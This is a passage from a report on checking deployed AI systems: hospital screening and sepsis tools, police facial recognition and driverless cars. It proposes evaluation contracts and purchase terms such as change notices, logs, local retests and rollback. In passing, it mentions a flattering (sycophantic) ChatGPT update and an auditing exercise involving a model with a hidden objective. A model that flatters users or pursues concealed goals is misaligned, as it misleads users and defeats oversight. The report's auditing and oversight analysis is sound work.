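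They also suggest recording what the inputs look like when the hospital accepts the system, as a baseline. In Grampian, an alarm on the software version in the image headers would have gone off with the first image after an upgrade, before anyone had counted a recall. Many such changes will be harmless, but each alarm only needs to prompt a short retest. A baseline can't reveal changes in input properties that the hospital didn't record.

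For the local test, the statement recommends predictive values over the AUROC because radiologists notice how many alerts are wrong. It also proposes counting how many findings the AI would add to the radiologists' own, sorting the AI's mistakes by type, and collecting "WOW cases", impressive catches that help win over staff. These cases are a poor basis for a purchase, since even a mediocre system will produce a few in a large enough batch.

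Once the AI is in use, a hospital can compare its output with the radiologist's final report. This takes little effort, but the radiologist has often seen the AI's answer first. If that answer leads the radiologist to make a mistake, the two will agree and the comparison will miss the error. The statement also advises hospitals to track cases that the AI never processed, a check that would have found the mammograms Mia never received.

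The statement is unclear about what should happen each year. In one place it calls for a yearly re-evaluation of every model's performance, and in another for a yearly re-evaluation of "the need to assess model performance", which a department could complete in a short meeting without testing any model.

The statement also seems to misreport its best example. It says a breast-screening AI's recall rate changed after an update to the AI, but this appears to be the Grampian case, in which the X-ray machines' software changed and the AI did not. A buyer whose contract required notice only of AI updates would not have been entitled to notice of that change.

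In the American Heart Association advisory *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) found that hospitals vary considerably in how they validate and monitor AI. They recommend matching the amount of checking to the risk.

### The evaluation contract

Vendors and operators are tempted to use monitoring data to prove more than it can. To prevent this, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract", a non-legal document that states what someone wants to claim about a system and what must be true for the data to support the claim.

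In automated driving, for example, California has required companies to report how often their test cars' automated systems disengaged. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will tend to report fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, even if its cars are no better. A company with ten times as many cars on the road will tend to have more crashes, but the national crash reports don't include the miles driven, so readers can't calculate crash rates from those reports alone.

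A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. That is a short distance for judging the rarest and worst outcomes. By the rule of three, 7.14 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is below about one per 2.4 million miles. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need some 300 million miles without one to show that its cars are no worse.

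Lin and colleagues list five ways in which data and claim can fail to match. Applied to Essex Police's log of 350 correct and four false alerts, as evidence that the system finds wanted people, they look like this:

| Possible mismatch | Question | Essex's log |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Do the recorded events measure the claimed ability? | They show that alerts are usually right, not that the system finds people |
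| Exposure | How many chances were there? | Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past |
| Domain | Under what conditions? | One force's cameras, before it changed the settings |
| Capture | Which events reach the record? | Alerts that staff dismissed on screen may be missing |
| Governance | Who holds the data and chooses the comparison? | The force, which also wants to use the system |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because whoever runs a system usually has the best data on it and the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would still let operators and vendors take part in evaluation, since outsiders often can't do it without them, but would have them disclose their methods and let others repeat the analysis under controlled access.

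They also argue for settling these questions before deployment, because some data, such as the video that Essex Police deletes, cannot be recovered later. Nobody has yet tried the proposal on a real purchase, and Lin and colleagues say its use outside driving needs more study.

### Terms for a purchase contract

Public rules leave most of the gaps in this report's cases to the buyer. Four terms would cover many of them.

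| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Announce every change to the model, its settings or its instructions, however small, before it takes effect | ChatGPT's flattering update, which OpenAI had not announced |
| Access to logs | Supply each output with its time, software version and threshold, and a list of cases the system failed to process | Mammograms that never reached Mia |
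| Local retest | Support a test on the operator's own cases before first use and after each relevant change | The sepsis model's AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan |
| Right to roll back | Keep the previous version available and restore it on request within a set time | Claude Code's caching bug, which lasted 15 days |

A hospital and its AI vendor have to notify each other of changes. The hospital would promise to tell the vendor about changes to its equipment, and would need the equipment's supplier to tell it about them.

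Logs should include scores below the threshold, so that the operator can look for missed cases. A hospital already holds its patients' records and could store these scores safely. A police force using facial recognition would have to keep data on thousands of passers-by who are not wanted for anything, so a regular test with volunteers is a better contract term.

The retest clause needs to state exactly what will be measured. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides were analysing the same data but defined fairness differently. A contract that promises only a "fair" or "accurate" system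 can lead to the same kind of dispute. For a sepsis alarm, the contract would specify the definition of sepsis, the patients to include, how late a score can come and still count as early, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV).

The contract should also say who pays for retests. A simple rule is that whoever makes a change pays for the retest it causes, so the vendor would pay after releasing a new model and the hospital after installing a new scanner. The operator would pay for routine retests, at an interval that depends on how fast the system drifts, as in micro1's case. Vendors will add their share to the price, but they will have a reason to combine small updates into fewer, better-tested ones.

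A right to roll back is useful only if the operator knows when to use it. The contract can set a trigger, such as a recall rate above an agreed limit in two batches running, and specify what happens to the fee while the system is off. Rolling back may also reopen a security hole that the newer version closed, and it can't fix a fault in the operator's own equipment.

Many buyers will not get these terms. A district council cannot renegotiate a chatbot's standard contract, but it can choose a service that offers fixed versions, buy jointly with other councils, or rerun its own test cases after every announced release. Essex Police, which relied heavily on its supplier's evidence when it bought its system, could have written a seeded test in Chelmsford into the contract and made part of the payment depend on the result.

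### Cost, small sites, secrecy and duplication

Brady and colleagues acknowledge that building continuous monitoring would cost too much for most institutions. They also warn that the licence fee is typically a small part of an AI's total cost, which includes integration, training and upkeep. But much of the checking in these cases took little staff time. Plotting the weekly share of patients with an alert takes minutes. If a nurse needs ten minutes to review a patient's record, checking 200 records a year takes about 33 hours. A hospital that can't spare those hours may also struggle to respond to the alerts.

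A more serious objection is that small hospitals see too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose a vendor claims a sensitivity of 90% and a hospital has only 20 sepsis cases in a year. If the claim is true, the alarm will flag 14 or fewer of them only about 1% of the time. If the real sensitivity is 50%, it will flag 14 or fewer about 98% of the time. Twenty cases are therefore enough to expose a gap as large as the one between the two Essex tests. They are too few to distinguish 90% from 85%, so the hospital would have to pool its cases with other hospitals to do that. Fifteen such hospitals would have 300 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about three and a half points. They would need similar patients and equipment, or the average could hide one hospital where the alarm fails.

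A local test needs only inputs and outputs, which the operator already has, so vendors' objection that testing exposes trade secrets does not apply to it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that these "black-box" audits have become more attractive as companies disclose less about their models. An auditor using this method can detect a problem more easily than find its cause. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. A vendor could give an independent auditor such access under a confidentiality agreement. Much of what a buyer needs is hardly secret. If the vendor had listed the X-ray machines on which it tested its AI, with the number of cancers for each, the Swiss screening programme would have had warning about its Philips machine.

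The last objection is that hundreds of hospitals would duplicate work by testing the same software. If each of the 731 hospitals with version 2 of Epic's model reviewed 200 records a year, the total would be about 24,000 hours, or the work of some 14 full-time staff. That is not much for an alarm used in so many hospitals, and sharing methods and results could reduce it. Brady and colleagues propose registries in which hospitals record how each AI performs, with details of the scanner and the patients. A hospital whose results had worsened could then see whether others with the same scanner had the same problem. Public bodies can also cut duplication. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission limit some requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection. Some local testing would still be needed, because results from Siemens scanners don't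 show how an AI performs on a Philips scanner.
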